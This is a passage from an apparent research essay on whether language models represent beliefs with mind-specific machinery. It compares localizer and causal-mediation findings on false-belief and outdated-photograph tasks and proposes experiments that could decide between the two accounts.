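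Each text in these tests contained only one alternative to reality. A signal that meant "not the real colour" would work equally well for a belief, a painting or yesterday, without representing what any of them is. When a text contained both what Alice believes now and what she used to believe, the model had a separate router for each, and neither could replace the other. Steele and colleagues say they don't know whether the routers for a belief and a painting would also separate if both appeared in one text. So the results show that the model has a common way of selecting something other than reality, but not that it fails to distinguish beliefs from paintings.

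Another of their results is harder to explain this way. In Qwen2.5-14B, they trained a part on beliefs that the model had to infer from what someone saw. The part kept 99.6% of its effect when used to control answers about the contents of paintings, which the model also had to infer. If inferring a belief from what someone saw produces information specific to minds, this part doesn't depend on it. But the part is located where the model stores the inferred colour, so it may carry only the result of the inference and not the steps.

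### Why localizers find a difference

These findings seem to conflict with the localizer experiments. The stricter LatentBeliefs localizer looks for units that respond more to false beliefs than to outdated notices, but we might not expect a model to have such units if it uses the same heads for beliefs and photographs.

The two methods look for different things. Consider three imaginary components and how strongly each responds to four kinds of story:

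| Component | False belief | True belief | Outdated photograph | Current photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects anything out of date | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Detects that a story is about a belief | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detects only false beliefs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A localizer that compares false beliefs with outdated photographs finds the components in the bottom two rows but misses the general detector, which responds equally to both kinds of story. Sahin and colleagues compared false beliefs with true beliefs, and outdated photographs with current ones. Their method finds the general detector in both comparisons, but it misses a component that detects that the story is about a belief. Such a component has the same output for both prompts in a pair, so copying that output from one prompt to the other changes nothing.

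Both results can therefore be correct. A model may have some components that distinguish people from photographs and others that detect outdated information, whether a person believes it or a photograph shows it. Neither method alone would show how the two kinds of component work together.

The methods also differ in that localizers select units by how they respond, while the mediation score measures a head's effect on the answer. A model's activations may encode a difference that the model doesn't use for the task. For instance, Steele and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that identified with perfect accuracy, in layers 1–28, whether a colour came from a statement about a belief or about reality. Yet the part of the activations that controlled the answers did not distinguish the two kinds of statement.

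A similar mismatch complicates comparisons with the brain. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Branden Bio and colleagues, which found that activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflects what someone believes but not whether the belief is true. The divergence heads seem to do nearly the opposite, signalling that a belief is out of date without indicating what the belief is. They are therefore a poor match for that brain region, so finding that they are also used for photographs doesn't show that models lack the specialization people seem to have.

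### An experiment that could decide

To find a component that detects only false beliefs, researchers need all four kinds of story from the table. They can then calculate

(false belief − true belief) − (outdated photograph − current photograph)

for each component. This is zero for the general detector and for the one that detects stories about beliefs, but 1 for the one that detects only false beliefs. Applying it to causal effects as well as responses would show whether the model uses the difference. Gemma-2-27B-it would be a good place to start, because both research groups have studied it.

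A story with more than one old location could then show what the shared signal does. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a truck on Elm Avenue. The truck moves to Oak Street, where Alice sees it for the first time, and she watches it move to Juniper Lane. The right answer to "Where would Alice go to find the truck?" is Juniper Lane. Researchers could replace the divergence heads' outputs on this question with their outputs from a run in which the question is about the photograph.

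| New answer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Oak Street | The signal means "use the earlier record", and something else connects that record to Alice |
| Elm Avenue | The signal also identifies the photograph or what it shows |
| Juniper Lane, as before | The model doesn't use the photograph's signal for Alice's belief |

The most interesting result would be Oak Street, which is where Alice would look if she had missed the last move and is not the answer to either original question. It would show that the model can combine a general signal with information about a particular person. Researchers could then replace Alice with a second camera and check whether the part that connects her to Oak Street also connects the camera to what it recorded. If it did, that part would not be specific to minds either.

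### What would make it mental?

Defenders of social world models can reply that a representation of a belief doesn't need parts used only for beliefs. A computer stores a bank balance and a video game score in the same kind of memory, and adds to both with the same circuits. The balance represents money because deposits and withdrawals change it and it determines whether a payment goes through. In the same way, a general signal for outdated information, a general code for places and a label for Alice could together represent her belief.

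The same may be true of people. Saxe raises the possibility that young children acquire a general understanding of representations rather than a specific understanding of beliefs. Even if that is right, it would be odd to conclude that a five-year-old who explains where Sally will look isn't thinking about Sally's mind.

The study by Sahin and colleagues also does not rule out machinery specific to minds at an earlier stage. They changed the heads' outputs only at the last token. By then, the model must have determined whether the belief, photograph or list is out of date, and the rules for this depend on which of them it is. In one of their stories, Alice dyes her hair and phones Jennifer to tell her the new colour. The call updates Jennifer's belief but not the photograph on Alice's ID card. A model that answers both questions correctly has to treat people and photographs differently somewhere.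 It might do so with a general understanding of how people come to know things, or just with separate associations for words such as "sees" and "calls".

The paper says its results leave open "additional belief-specific computations". It also predicts the same pattern in other theory-of-mind tasks only if those tasks involve comparing two states of affairs. This fits the argument in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) that someone can have a theory of mind without being able to reason about false beliefs. If so, a model could solve false-belief tasks with general machinery and still have more specialized machinery for desires or intentions.

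Whether a combination of general parts represents a belief depends on what changes it and what it affects. Beliefs differ from photographs in several ways that researchers could test:

| A belief | A photograph | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Changes when the person hears news | Stays the same | Tell Alice that the truck has moved, and check that the signal changes for her but not for the photograph |
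| Guides actions together with desires | Wants nothing | Change where Alice thinks the truck is, and check that this affects where she goes only if she wants tacos |
| Leads to other beliefs | Leads to no conclusions | Say that Alice knows Elm Avenue is closed to customers, and check whether the model predicts that she will expect to find no queue |
| May treat one person as two | Shows whoever was in front of the camera | Say that Tom doesn't know his dull neighbour is the columnist he admires, and check that the model keeps his opinions of them apart |

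The last difference matters most to philosophers. Steele and colleagues point out that their experiments don't test this property of beliefs, although it is the main reason formal theories treat beliefs as a special case.

There is some evidence on actions from Sahin and colleagues, who used three sets of belief stories with questions about where Alice would go, what Jennifer would say and where Sarah would look for her book. But they averaged the heads' effects over the three sets, which hides any differences between the sets. The test in which Alice's desire changes would be more demanding, because an outdated record of the truck's location doesn't determine what she will do.

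A sceptic could still say, as Penn and Povinelli did about chimpanzees, that each of these results might come from a rule about observable things. That objection becomes less convincing with each test the model passes using the same internal state, because the sceptic needs another rule every time. If the state only records that Alice's information is old, "outdated record" is the better name for it. If it also changes when someone tells her the news, combines with what she wants and leads her to further conclusions, it does most of what people expect a belief to do, even if the model also uses every part of it for photographs.
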